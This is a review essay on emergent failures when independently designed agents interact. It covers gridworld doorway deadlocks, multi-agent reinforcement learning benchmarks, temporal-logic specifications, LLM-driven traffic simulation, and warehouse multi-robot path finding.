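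The learners' repairs also need information that the original agents lacked. The new distance measure depends on the other agent's position, and assigning the auxiliary target requires comparing both agents' distances to choose which one makes the detour. Altmann and colleagues proposed these repairs for cases where agents can't plan with global information, but the repairs still require a little of it.

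### What a small grid does well

A reader can trace both agents' paths on a grid this small and find the step where something goes wrong, but an engineer who sees average speed fall in a simulation of a thousand vehicles may not know which encounter started the slowdown.

The cause is also easy to isolate. Each agent succeeds alone, so the failure must come from combining them. Planners and learners fail in the same way, which rules out a quirk of neural networks or of one training run. Since nothing else on the grid changes between runs, a researcher can change one cost or one observation and attribute any difference in the result to it.

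Gridworlds are a good place to start because a failure in such a simple setting needs no complicated explanation, and anyone with a laptop can reproduce it. Two agents getting along on a grid is much weaker evidence, because the grid may lack whatever would have made them fail.

### What the grid leaves out

**Continuous motion and delay.** Gridworld agents move simultaneously and in whole steps. On a square grid, any detour adds an even number of steps, so the two-step delay in the doorway is the smallest possible. A real robot could instead slow down for half a second. But real robots also react late, so two of them might approach the door at almost the same time, brake when they notice each other, wait equally long and set off again together. The grid can't show this because it doesn't model reaction time.

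A plan on a grid still has to become a path with speeds that real motors can manage, and *Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) explains why a finer grid doesn't easily solve this problem. Large cells can make the timing impossible to achieve, but shrinking them makes the number of states grow exponentially. *GRACE* (2026), a simulator and benchmark for planning robots' paths, lets researchers compare grid models with continuous ones under a single protocol. It could help to show which grid results still hold under realistic movement, although it covers only two dimensions and maps that don't change.

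With two robots, sending one to an auxiliary cell clears the door. If ten robots follow the same rule, several may have to visit that cell at once, and the queue moves from the door to the cell. Three or more robots can also get stuck in a cycle that a two-robot test can't reproduce, in which one robot waits for a second, the second for a third and the third for the first.

Altmann and colleagues trained their two learners separately, but both used the same algorithm, rewards and type of observation. Machines from different suppliers could differ in all of these. The suppliers might also apply the same repair without telling each other. For example, if both robots at the door took a two-step detour, they would arrive together again.

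*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows that agents can predict familiar partners' actions almost as well without observing them. Four agents had to predict one another's actions, and each could observe what its two neighbours had just done. "Blind" agents, trained without any observations, scored 8.9 to 9.2, compared with 9.6 to 10.0 for the sighted ones. Because the four had trained together, they had settled on fixed habits and had no need to watch each other.

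Tessera and colleagues then replaced two of the four agents with ones that followed fixed rules. Scores fell to between 4.0 and 4.8, and sighted agents did no better than blind ones. When they trained new agents alongside partners that repeated cycles of actions from a random starting point, the new agents with memory learned to predict the cycles, while blind agents failed. So the same kind of agent can learn to watch its partners if the task requires it. A benchmark that always tests agents with their training partners would not show whether they had learned to do this.

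Neither gridworld contains people. A worker who sees a robot turn away from a door may think it is giving way, walk through, and meet the robot on its way back from the auxiliary cell. People also change their habits. If staff learn that the robots always stop for them, they may start stepping out in front, and routes that worked in the first month could jam in the third. Simulated pedestrians with fixed behaviour wouldn't reveal this change.

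**Shared resources outside the grid.** Agents in the gridworlds have no batteries and need no help. Robots that never get in each other's way can still compete for a charger, a radio channel or a remote operator's attention. A fleet with clear routes all day might still run out of chargers if every battery gets low in the same hour. A single outside event can also affect every machine at once, as when a blackout stalled robotaxis in San Francisco.

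The global specification, F*, may be incomplete. If it required only that every coin be collected, however long it took, the trailing agent would break no rule. If battery charge mattered more than time, the best solution might be to leave one agent parked, which the experiment would count as a failure. Altmann and colleagues suggest that human feedback could help find such gaps. That seems right, but people watching the grid can only object to what it displays, and it doesn't show battery charge.

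### High scores without observation

Adding detail doesn't guarantee a better test. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) looks far more demanding than the doorway. It consists of 14 battles from the video game StarCraft II, in which each army unit is controlled by a separate agent with a limited field of view. By 2022, the best algorithms won almost every battle, and many researchers had used SMAC to show that their agents could cooperate with partial information.

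Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested this by training agents that received only the number of steps since the start and the identity of their own unit, so they couldn't see friends or enemies. These agents did worse overall than agents with normal observations, but they did equally well on several maps and failed to learn a good policy on only four.

This was possible because each battle started with the same units in the same places and then unfolded in much the same way. If nothing in a task is random, an agent can memorise a fixed list of moves that works as well as any policy that reacts to events. The doorway task has the same weakness, because its layout never changes and its moves always have the same effect. A memorised detour would solve it, so a benchmark built from that one room couldn't distinguish a robot that gives way from one that has memorised the steps.

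Ellis and colleagues therefore built SMACv2, in which the units and their starting positions vary at random from one battle to the next. Agents given only the time and their own identity couldn't learn a good policy on any of its maps. In an extension, only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to keep seeing it, so the team has to find a way to share information. The standard algorithms performed poorly on that version.

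Four years later, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, examined 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks for cooperating agents. One test compared agents with memory to agents that reacted only to what they could currently see. Memory should help if a task hides important information, but it made a significant difference in only 16 scenarios.

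A second test checked whether one agent's private information helped to predict another agent's actions. It did in 6 of 9 maps based on the original SMAC and in 2 of 3 based on SMACv2. Tessera and colleagues conclude that the redesign may not have increased the flow of information between agents as intended. Three maps are very few for that conclusion, and the test detects whether such a link exists but doesn't measure how much the task depends on it. The agents were also trained with two common algorithms, and better algorithms might make more use of the hidden information.

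The Multi-Particle Environments were the only group of tasks to pass every test in every scenario, and also one of the simplest. In them, a few agents move around a plain two-dimensional space. One task requires the agents to spread out over different landmarks without communicating, which is close to what the coin collectors failed to do. This suggests that a simple setting, such as a gridworld, can be a demanding test if the agents can't get something they need from one another.

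Relying on one benchmark is still risky. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) found that many algorithms with top results on SMAC and a football simulation could fall behind standard methods on other cooperative tasks. Ellis and colleagues likewise recommend testing on several benchmarks.

### Written specifications for several agents

The benchmarks above mostly report rewards or wins, and none has a global specification that a program can check as true or false. A newer benchmark comes closer to Altmann's account by giving agents their tasks in temporal logic, the language that Winfield and colleagues used for swarms.

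*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) contains 19 variants of navigation and robot-arm tasks. In the multi-agent variant, two robots drive among coloured zones. One specification requires the first robot to avoid magenta and yellow until it has reached blue, and then to visit green, while the second robot has a similar list. Others require both robots to be in blue at the same time, then both in yellow, then both in green. A program checks whether each run satisfies the whole specification.

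Of the three learning methods tested on the benchmark, the best satisfied the specification in 80% of runs when the robots had independent tasks and 69% when they had to cooperate. It had reached 96% to 98% on specifications for a single robot in the same kind of environment. Two robots that each succeed 96% of the time, independently of each other, would both succeed in about 92% of runs, so 80% is lower than one might expect. But the specifications were different, and measuring how much of the gap is emergent failure would require running each robot alone on its own half of the specification.

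The robots had trained alone, as in Altmann's experiments. Guo and colleagues then tested them together, but state that "collision between agents is not considered", so two robots could crash on their way to the blue zone and still count as a success. This is more serious in the cooperative tasks, which bring both robots to the same zone at the same time. The methods also have no communication, so one robot can't wait until it hears that the other has finished. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their coloured zones as relatively abstract.

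The same group's next paper fills several of these gaps. Guo, Işık and colleagues (2026), in *SpecMAGIC*, present a training and planning method, not a benchmark, but they also add ways to write down what agents owe one another:

- α Req β means that β must happen before α happens for the first time. EachReq applies the same condition each time α happens anew.
- Sync requires at least m agents to meet a condition at the same moment. Async lets them meet it at different times.

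The doorway rule is easy to write in this language. "Robot 2 is in the doorway Req robot 1 is in the far room" lets robot 1 go first. Unlike a rule against collisions, this formula is also false if robot 1 never gets to the far room, so the deadlock would violate it.

In SpecMAGIC, a central planner divides the specification into small tasks and tells each robot which one to do next. The robots learn to carry out these tasks while others move around them, and they lose reward if they collide. With three robots and specifications that combined individual tasks with both kinds of coordination, the method satisfied the specification in 91% of runs. This fell to 83% when the specifications were longer than those used in training. Guo and colleagues prove that any plan the planner returns satisfies the global specification. The failures occur because the robots' learned policies don't always carry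 out the plan.

They also tested teams of three, five and ten robots. Success fell noticeably when a team was larger than the one the robots had trained in, which Guo and colleagues attribute to crowding and unfamiliar observations. Larger teams also had more coordination rules to follow, so team size wasn't the only thing that changed. Some of the evidence separates the two factors, because robots trained in a team of five did better on the same ten-robot tasks than robots trained in a team of three. Experience with crowds evidently matters, and an experiment with two agents can't provide it.

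All the robots in SpecMAGIC are identical points that drive among coloured zones, and the planner has to know every robot's tasks in advance. In a warehouse with two suppliers, both companies would first have to agree to share that information and let one program control all the machines.

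## Traffic simulation benchmarks

No single program controls all the cars on a public road, and their drivers have separate destinations and don't share their plans. Yet a car that hesitates at a junction delays everyone behind it. In the *VehicleArena* benchmark (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), large language models drive cars in simulated city traffic. The benchmark measures what happens to the other cars as well as to the one under test.

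### Language models at the wheel

The traffic runs in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source program widely used in traffic research. SUMO is a *microscopic* simulator, which means it calculates the position and speed of each vehicle separately instead of treating traffic as a flow. Its built-in drivers follow simple rules. By default, for example, a car drives at the highest speed from which it could still stop safely if the car ahead braked. In VehicleArena, SUMO moves all the vehicles forward in steps of 0.1 seconds, and the benchmark renders the result as a 3D city.

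SUMO's rules control most of the cars, and language models control the rest. The program calls each model at intervals with the latest observations, and the model can set a target speed, brake, change to an adjacent lane or choose a turn at the next junction. SUMO then carries out the command as far as the car's physical limits and the surrounding traffic allow. If the program calls several models at the same simulated moment, it gives them all the same state of the road, and SUMO applies their commands together, as in a Markov game.

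In each of these cars, another language model plays a passenger who may ask for music, a different route or a slower speed. A third model grades how well the driver met the requests. Each driver has its own destination, and the benchmark gives the drivers no shared goal or agreed way of communicating.

Yang and colleagues test each model on 112 tasks. In 80 of them, the model drives one car, the *ego vehicle*, and SUMO drives all the others. In the other 32, language models drive four cars and SUMO drives about ten more. The model being tested still drives the ego vehicle, while Qwen3.8-27B always drives the other three, called *peers*, with a different personality prompt for each. These multi-agent tasks include merges, left turns across oncoming traffic, four-way junctions and cars meeting on a narrow road, which closely resemble the example of the two robots at the door.

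### The matched baseline and the deadline

Yang and colleagues run each scene twice, first with SUMO driving the ego vehicle and then with the model being tested in its place. Everything else keeps the same settings, including the map, the surrounding traffic, and the peers' prompts and passengers. The peers may behave differently in the second run because they respond to the ego vehicle, and the comparison is designed to capture those differences.

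The baseline run also sets the deadline for the task:

T_limit = max(T_cal, T_event) + Δ

Here T_cal is the time when the last required SUMO-controlled car arrives, T_event is the time of the last scheduled event, such as a change in the weather, and Δ is normally 10 seconds. In the multi-agent tasks, the deadline averages 50 seconds and the ego vehicle's route averages 200 metres. To cover that distance in that time, the vehicle must average about 14 km/h, including stops.

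### Safe driving and late arrivals

A trip counts as complete if the ego vehicle arrives by the deadline without a collision or a route failure. A separate driving score starts at 100 and falls with each violation, for example by 10 points for blocking an intersection and 5 for an unjustified stop. An at-fault collision or a red-light violation sets it to zero.

| Model | Trips completed, single-agent (%) | Trips completed, multi-agent (%) | Driving score, multi-agent | Mean speed, all tasks (km/h) | Collisions, all tasks |
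|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 65.0 | 65.6 | 82.4 | 19.2 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 62.5 | 56.3 | 81.7 | 19.0 | 4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 51.3 | 40.6 | 71.4 | 18.6 | 4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.0 | 62.5 | 80.9 | 18.5 | 3 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 40.0 | 62.5 | 80.0 | 16.8 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 36.3 | 40.6 | 74.0 | 16.9 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 21.3 | 25.0 | 53.3 | 14.8 | 18 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 9.4 | 87.2 | 11.4 | 0 |
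| Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.5 | 18.8 | 44.5 | 14.3 | 27 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had no collisions and the highest driving score in the multi-agent tasks, but it completed only 3 of the 32 (9.4%). At its average speed, a car covers about 160 metres in 50 seconds, which is not enough to complete a typical route. Slow driving barely affects the driving score because it is not on the list of violations, which includes speeding and unjustified stops. Driving this slowly was not necessary to avoid collisions, since MiMo-V2.6-Pro also had none and completed 62.5% of the same tasks.

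GLM-5.3-Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro did much better on the multi-agent tasks than on the single-agent tasks, probably in part because the multi-agent routes are only half as long on average. The difference between the two columns therefore can't be used to measure the effect of adding more independent drivers.

Small differences in the table mean little. Each task in the multi-agent column accounts for about three percentage points, so the top three models there are a single task apart. Yang and colleagues ran each model three times per task, but every published completion rate equals a whole number of tasks out of 80 or 32, so the table doesn't show how much the repeated runs varied.

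Some drivers were late because they did what their passengers asked. With the ego vehicle's passenger switched off, Kimi-K3's completion rate over all tasks rose from 48.2% to 59.8%, and GLM-5.3-Flash's rose from 50.0% to 63.4%. Kimi-K3 completed 21 tasks only when it had no passenger. In nine of them, the passenger had asked for a low speed, the model had complied, and the car had run out of time. One passenger asked the driver to slow to about 20 km/h in fog. The deadline comes from a run by SUMO's driver, which takes no such requests. The local specification can thus require a driver to obey the passenger and meet the deadline when it can't do both, which ISO would call an insufficiency of specification.

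### Measuring the harm to other cars

To measure externalities, Yang and colleagues compare what happens to each of the other required vehicles, including the peers, in the two runs. Let a be a vehicle's arrival time and q the time it spends queueing. M marks the run with the model and S the run with SUMO. The notation [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. There are four measures:

- **Arrival delay** is the sum of [a_M − a_S]₊ over vehicles that arrive in both runs, averaged over the tasks.
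- **Queueing delay** is the sum of [q_M − q_S]₊ over all the vehicles, also averaged over the tasks.
- **Added collisions** are the change in the percentage of vehicles that have at least one collision.
- **Added non-arrivals** are the change in the percentage of vehicles that fail to arrive.

Suppose the model makes one car arrive 8 seconds late and another 6 seconds early, and leaves a third unaffected. The arrival delay is 8 seconds, not 2, because the formula counts early arrivals as zero instead of subtracting them. This is appropriate for measuring an externality, since the delayed driver doesn't benefit from the other's early arrival.

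However, the formula also counts random variation as harm. The peers' language models don't always respond identically, so some cars would arrive earlier and others later even if the ego vehicle's driver were just as good as SUMO's, and the formula counts only the delays. Running the SUMO baseline twice and comparing the runs would show how much delay arises by chance.

Yang and colleagues report that every model they tested lowered the arrival rate of surrounding vehicles in the matched multi-agent runs. They plot the externality measures for seven of the nine models and don't tabulate the values, so the size of each fall is hard to judge. The way they set the deadline also makes a fall likely. It comes at least about ten seconds after the last required SUMO-controlled car arrives in the baseline run, so all of those cars arrive in time in that run. A new driver in the ego vehicle can only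 keep their arrival rate at 100% or lower it. Only the three peers could improve on the baseline, because the deadline isn't set to come after their arrivals. A fairer test would set the deadline from one group of baseline runs and measure arrivals in another.

The models differed in the kind of harm they caused. In the single-agent tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol imposed the largest burden, mainly through delays and missed trips. Qwen3.8-Max imposed the smallest burden in the multi-agent tasks, where the surrounding cars had fewer collisions than with SUMO driving. These rankings depend on how the researchers scale the measures before averaging them. One extra percentage point of collisions adds 80 points to the collision axis, while one extra percentage point of non-arrivals adds only 1 point to its axis. Yang and colleagues call the average a visual summary and don't use it as a score.

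The most interesting result for the study of emergence is that Qwen3.8-27B imposed the smallest burden of the seven models in the single-agent tasks and the largest in the multi-agent tasks, where the three peers run the same model. The model may be harmless among SUMO's cars but harmful among copies of itself, or the pattern may come from the scenes, which differ between the two groups of tasks. Replacing SUMO's drivers with language models one at a time in the same scene would distinguish between these explanations.

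### How the results fit local and global specifications

In VehicleArena, the local specification F̂ᵢ is fairly clear. Each language model should bring its car to the destination on time and without a collision, and serve its passenger along the way. Yang and colleagues don't state a global specification F*, but one candidate is "every required vehicle arrives by the deadline without a collision", which is either true or false of a run. The externality measures are differences between two runs, so to use them in F*, someone would have to decide how much extra delay counts as a violation.

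GPT-5.6 Sol usually violates its local specification by failing to complete its own trip, so most of the delays it causes don't count as emergent failures. The peers are also unreliable, since the model that drives them completed only 36.3% of the single-agent tasks when it drove the ego vehicle. The published averages therefore combine possible emergent failures with much poor driving.

The benchmark can already be used to separate failures of individual models from failures of the combination, because either SUMO or a language model can drive any of the participating cars. For each multi-agent task, a researcher could add four runs, each with one language model in its usual car and SUMO driving the other three. If all four runs succeed and the run with all four models fails, the failure comes from the combination.

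The multi-agent tasks could show only some kinds of emergence, because they last less than 75 seconds, involve four model-driven cars and have no pedestrians. A traffic jam has little time to build up, and the stop-and-go waves seen on real roads need longer lines of cars. The baseline is SUMO's simulated driver, so a model that delays traffic more than the baseline does might still delay it less than a human would. Yang and colleagues call for longer episodes, richer sensing, a wider range of road cultures and tests of transfer to real driving data.

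In *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Sabir, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 42 groups of related studies on transport systems built around large AI models. In 14 of them, the system used the results of its earlier actions to change a later decision. Researchers had tested 13 of these systems only in simulations that respond to the system's actions, and the other in a controlled real-world trial. None had been through sustained routine use.

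### Traffic rules as formulas

VehicleArena's driving score depends on a list of violations that its designers programmed one by one. Researchers can also write traffic rules in temporal logic, so that a general-purpose program can check them against any recorded or simulated trip. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) did this for dual carriageways and evaluated their rules on a public dataset. They point out that traffic law is vague, so someone has to interpret a rule before writing it as a formula.

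Researchers have formalised traffic rules in *linear temporal logic*, which describes the order of events. *Metric temporal logic* adds time limits, such as "within three seconds". *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, lists formalisations of the rules for interstates and intersections. Some of this work comes from the researchers behind CommonRoad, a public collection of driving scenarios for comparing motion planners.

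Keeping a safe distance is a good example. A simplified version of the rule is:

always (car ahead ∧ ¬ recent cut-in → gap ≥ d)

"Car ahead" is true if there is another car in front in the same lane. "Recent cut-in" is true if that car moved into the lane during the last three seconds. The arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not". The required gap d follows from the stopping distances of the two cars:

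d = v·t + v²/(2b) − u²/(2b)

Here v is the speed of the car behind, u is the speed of the car in front, t is the rear driver's reaction time and b is the rate at which both cars can brake. If the rear car travels at 20 metres per second, the front car travels at 15, the reaction time is one second and both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, then d = 20 + 40 − 22.5 = 37.5 metres.

A checking program evaluates the statement at each time step. Suppose the gap is 30 metres. If the front car has been there for a minute, the statement is false and the rear driver has broken the rule. If the front car cut in one second ago, the condition before the arrow is false, so the rear driver has not broken the rule and has two more seconds to restore the gap. Without this exception, a reckless driver could make a careful one break the rule, and a multi-agent benchmark would count the violation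 against the wrong agent.

Junctions are harder to formalise than a single lane because the rules depend on where the roads and cars are. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) found that only one of the earlier approaches it reviewed covered junctions, and that none formalised the spatial side of the rules. Rules can also conflict. The same paper describes a formalisation of Queensland's overtaking rules that resolves conflicts by giving some rules priority over others. *Ensuring Safety at Intelligent Intersections* (2024) combined temporal logic with reachability analysis, which calculates the states a vehicle can reach, to test whether vehicles can satisfy the rules of an intersection.

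*Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (2021) applied such checks to SUMO, the simulator that VehicleArena uses, by connecting it to Breach, a tool that tests vehicle trajectories against formulas. Its specifications covered only the timing of individual vehicles' behaviour, and the paper recommends adding monitors for quantities that describe the traffic as a whole.

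Those monitors matter because a group of cars can obey every rule and still get stuck. In many countries, a driver at an unmarked junction must give way to traffic from the right. For car i, a simplified rule is:

always (another car waits on the right of car i → car i does not enter)

If four cars reach a crossroads at the same time, one from each direction, every car has another on its right. None of them enters, and all four formulas stay true while they wait. Human drivers usually solve this by waving someone through, but for driverless cars the deadlock is an emergent failure if F* requires every car to get across eventually. Formal traffic rules are therefore useful for writing the local specifications, but a benchmark needs a separate statement of what the traffic as a whole should achieve.

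### How realistic are the other drivers?

The effect of a new driver on traffic also depends on how the surrounding drivers respond. Drivers in SUMO follow fixed rules, while those in some other simulators are learned from recordings of real traffic. The best-known comparison of learned simulators is *Sim Agents*, run by the robotaxi operator Waymo. It gives each simulator a map and one second of recorded traffic. The simulator must then produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, which Waymo compares with what really happened.

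The comparison uses features of motion (such as speed and acceleration), interaction (such as collisions and the distance to the nearest object) and position on the map (such as leaving the road or running a red light). For each feature, Waymo estimates the probability of the recorded value from the 32 simulated ones. For example, if a car's speed falls in the same range as the recorded speed in 8 of the 32 simulations, the estimated probability is 0.25.

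Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, write the overall score as

score = Σ_d w_d · P_d

P_d is the geometric mean of these probabilities for feature d over all cars and time steps. The weight w_d determines how much the feature counts. For instance, if the probabilities at two time steps are 0.5 and 0.125, the geometric mean is √(0.5 × 0.125) = 0.25. Even a perfect simulator would score less than 1, because real drivers don't all do the same thing in the same situation and the recording contains only one outcome.

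*Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) reports a score of 0.3985 for cars that simply keep their current speed and direction. In the comparison by Ahmadi and colleagues, their own simulator scores highest at 0.7867, followed by TrajTok at 0.7861. This is close to a tie, since the standard error on a related dataset was about 0.0003. Ahmadi and colleagues gave every simulator a perfect mark for traffic lights because earlier versions of the challenge didn't measure them, so their figures aren't directly comparable with official scores under the 2025 rules. Waymo's *Challenges* lists no formal competition for 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

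Ahmadi and colleagues trained their simulator with the realism score as its reward. They acknowledge that scores may be levelling off because the measure is flawed, not because the simulators are nearly perfect. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) provides some evidence for this concern. The simulator SMART, trained on 52 days of human driving, scored 0.755. Drivers trained largely by practising against each other scored 0.725, yet they had fewer collisions and completed more of their trips.

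The score is also a poor measure of how simulated drivers respond to an unfamiliar car. Entrants in Waymo's challenge simulate both the autonomous vehicle and the traffic around it. The rules require a separate model for each, so that the traffic model could in principle work with a different vehicle, but the challenge never substitutes one. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does, by replacing the autonomous vehicle's path in 2,636 recorded scenes with a new one, which might turn another way, change lanes or stop. When the other cars were replayed exactly as recorded, there was a collision with the vehicle in 83% of the scenes.

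The learned simulators avoided most of these collisions, so their drivers do react. However, the simulators that looked safest when they controlled every vehicle became much less safe when the autonomous vehicle followed its new path. With SMART, the average number of cars per scene that caused a collision with the autonomous vehicle rose about elevenfold, from 0.0125 to 0.1419. With TrajTok, it rose from 0.0099 to 0.1407. Some of this increase reflects harder situations, because Zhang and colleagues chose paths that would force other cars to respond. But a simulator that controls every car also never has to respond to unexpected driving, much like Tessera's agents among their training partners.

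The autonomous vehicle in ReactSim-Bench follows a fixed path, so the benchmark tests only how the other cars respond to it. In VehicleArena, both sides respond, but most of the surrounding drivers follow SUMO's rules, and nobody has compared their behaviour with recordings of people driving in the same scenes. A benchmark for emergence needs surrounding drivers that behave like people and react sensibly to a car that behaves in a new way.

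Simulated drivers should also differ, since a simulation with only average drivers may miss problems that a few impatient ones would cause. Lu and colleagues built a simulator that lets engineers adjust each car's preferences for safety, speed, acceleration and staying on the road. It scored 0.7145 on Waymo's official 2025 test, below the leading simulators, but it would let a researcher repeat a scene with more or fewer cautious drivers. Lu and colleagues warn that the adjustments need checking for physical plausibility, because a car can appear to follow an instruction while moving unrealistically.

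### Effects on traffic as a whole

Some collective effects depend on thousands of drivers choosing routes across a city. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described one in 1968, in which a new road makes every journey longer. In a common version, 4,000 drivers have two routes between two towns. Each route has a narrow stretch that takes n/100 minutes, where n is the number of cars on it, and a wide stretch that always takes 45 minutes. Before the new road is built, the drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes.

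The city then builds a shortcut that takes no time and connects the two narrow stretches. Every driver now does best by using both stretches, which takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 85 minutes, so nobody has a reason to change. All the drivers satisfy the local specification "take the fastest route available", but the traffic violates any global specification that requires journeys to be no slower than before. A benchmark made of 200-metre trips couldn't show this, because the effect needs alternative routes and enough cars to congest them.

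In *IntersectionZoo* (2024), agents control a fleet of vehicles in a city's road network and have to reduce the whole fleet's emissions, for instance by approaching junctions without unnecessary braking and acceleration. Its one million traffic scenarios are based on data about factors such as temperature, road conditions and travel demand. Popular multi-agent learning algorithms had difficulty generalising to new scenarios, so results from a single junction may not hold elsewhere. Because the fleet shares one goal, the benchmark is of little use for studying conflicts between drivers who want different things.

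Emergency vehicles create such a conflict, since an ambulance gets through faster when other cars move aside and lose time. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by combining SUMO with CARLA, a driving simulator that also models cameras and other sensors. Its seven types of scene include an ambulance that crosses a junction on a red light and cars that pull over to open a corridor for it. The ambulance changes the behaviour of all the traffic around it. The benchmark scores how well AI systems detect vehicles, predict their paths and recognise risks, but not how much time the ambulance gains or the other drivers lose.

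The platform could support that measurement. Zhu and colleagues designed a matched baseline in which the same vehicle follows the same route through the same traffic without an emergency, but they left it out of the benchmark's first version.

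## Simulated warehouses, factories and city energy systems

Warehouse robots, unlike cars on a public road, often belong to one company, and a single program can plan all their routes, but they still get in each other's way. Factory machines can end up waiting for one another, and car chargers that all respond to the same low electricity price can overload the local grid. Simulations already measure parts of each problem.

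### Multi-agent path finding

*Multi-agent path finding* (MAPF) is the problem of moving several agents from their starting points to their goals without collisions. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines it on a graph, a set of places joined by links. At each step, an agent moves to a neighbouring place or waits. Two agents collide if they enter the same place or cross the same link at the same step. The aim is to get every agent to its goal in the fewest total actions.

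Warehouse robots make one delivery after another, so in *lifelong* MAPF an agent that reaches its goal gets a new one. The aim is to maximise *throughput*, the average number of goals all agents together reach per step. If 100 robots reach 1,600 goals in 500 steps, the throughput is 3.2.

The best-known test of lifelong MAPF is the League of Robot Runners, a competition sponsored by Amazon Robotics. Its 2023 edition had up to 10,000 robots on one map and gave the planning program one second per step. Robots had to turn before moving in a new direction. Jiang and colleagues won the overall prize.

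### More robots, fewer deliveries

The team measured how throughput changes as robots are added to a small map with 819 free cells. PIBT is a fast planner in which robots with higher priority make others move out of the way. WPPL, the winning program, uses PIBT to plan the next 10 to 20 steps, then uses its remaining time to improve that plan. "Guidance" means the team changed the weights for moves between certain cells to steer robots away from busy areas.

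| Robots | Free cells occupied | PIBT | WPPL | WPPL with manual guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 2.21 | 3.20 | 3.08 |
| 200 | 24% | 2.55 | 5.69 | 5.72 |
| 400 | 49% | 1.58 | 4.79 | 7.04 |
| 600 | 73% | 1.81 | 2.44 | 5.26 |
| 800 | 98% | 1.34 | 1.04 | 1.47 |

With WPPL and no guidance, 800 robots reach less than a fifth as many goals per step as 200 robots. The runs with more robots also lasted longer (up to 2,000 steps instead of 500), which gave jams more time to build up, so the comparison isn't perfectly even.

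Adding robots can reduce throughput even when a map is far from full. On a much larger map called Game, 4,000 robots occupy only 9% of the free cells, but throughput was highest with 2,500. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to dead ends and narrow corridors, where too many robots gather at once. They therefore disabled 1,500 randomly chosen robots, which then moved only when others pushed them aside. Throughput was 47% lower with all 4,000 active than with these robots disabled.

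A plausible pair of specifications for such a warehouse would be:

- **F\*:** every order arrives within 30 minutes, and no robots collide.
- **F̂ᵢ:** robot i takes a shortest route to its current goal and never enters an occupied cell.

A robot alone in the building satisfies both. In a crowd, every robot can satisfy F̂ᵢ and still deliver late, which makes the delay an emergent failure. Throughput is only a rough substitute for this F\*. Each of the 1,500 disabled robots had its own goal, and throughput doesn't fall if no robot ever reaches those goals, as long as the other robots work faster. A deadline for each order would reveal the problem. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) reports that in the competition's 2024 edition, the program now assigns tasks as well as planning paths. It could therefore give a stranded order to another robot, which makes the problem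 easier to avoid.

### Short-sighted planning and traffic rules

WPPL is meant to improve on PIBT's moves, but without guidance it sometimes did worse. In a warehouse with 8,000 robots, PIBT reached 10.37 goals per step and WPPL reached 5.89. WPPL searches for the best plan over a short window and assumes that every robot will have a clear path afterwards. A plan can therefore score well over 15 steps while sending hundreds of robots towards the same aisle. Here the local specification covers a short period instead of a single robot, but meeting it similarly does not guarantee meeting the global one.

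Guidance raised the two planners' throughput to 30.07 and 31.34 goals per step. Jiang and colleagues adjusted the costs by hand after seeing where robots had waited, so guidance, like Altmann's repair for the coin collectors, depended on knowing the failure in advance.

Simple traffic rules don't always help this much. *Congestion Mitigation Path Planning for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Navigation in Dense Environments* (2025) tested a rule that made robots prefer one direction in odd-numbered rows and columns and the opposite direction in even-numbered ones, so that they tended to keep to one side. The rule brought only marginal gains over plain PIBT.

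The results also depend on how the simulated robots turn. When Jiang and colleagues let robots move in any of the four directions without turning first, WPPL's throughput without guidance was almost three times PIBT's in the 8,000-robot warehouse. This small change in fidelity reversed the planners' ranking, and the results don't show whether more realistic movement would reverse it again.

### How benchmarks measure a jam

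Throughput can show that a fleet has slowed down, but not why. *GRAND* (2025), which presents a method for assigning tasks to robots, also counts *conflicts*, when a robot can't make its preferred move and has to make another. On one map, the method had 20% fewer conflicts than a winning League program. Its throughput was about 10% higher on two medium-sized maps and 4.3% higher on the largest. *Lifelong LaCAM with Local Guidance for Lifelong MAPF* (2026) reports about 30% more throughput than PIBT with up to 10,000 robots. It also describes a yes-or-no test for gridlock, in which a run ends as a failure once more than half of the robots have stopped moving. F\* needs a statement of this kind, although this one would miss ten robots stuck at a door in a large fleet.

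In the League, one program chooses every move, so no robot has a policy of its own. *POGEMA* (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark closer to Altmann's setting. It supports robots that see only the cells around them and choose their own moves, as well as central planners. The maps include mazes, warehouses, pieces of real cities and small puzzles that robots can solve only by cooperating. In the lifelong tasks, a central planner called RHCR did best on every measure except computing time. Later work uses the same tasks. For instance, *Sequence Pathfinder for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in the Warehouse* (2025) compares methods on them with 8 to 64 robots and reports throughput for each team size.

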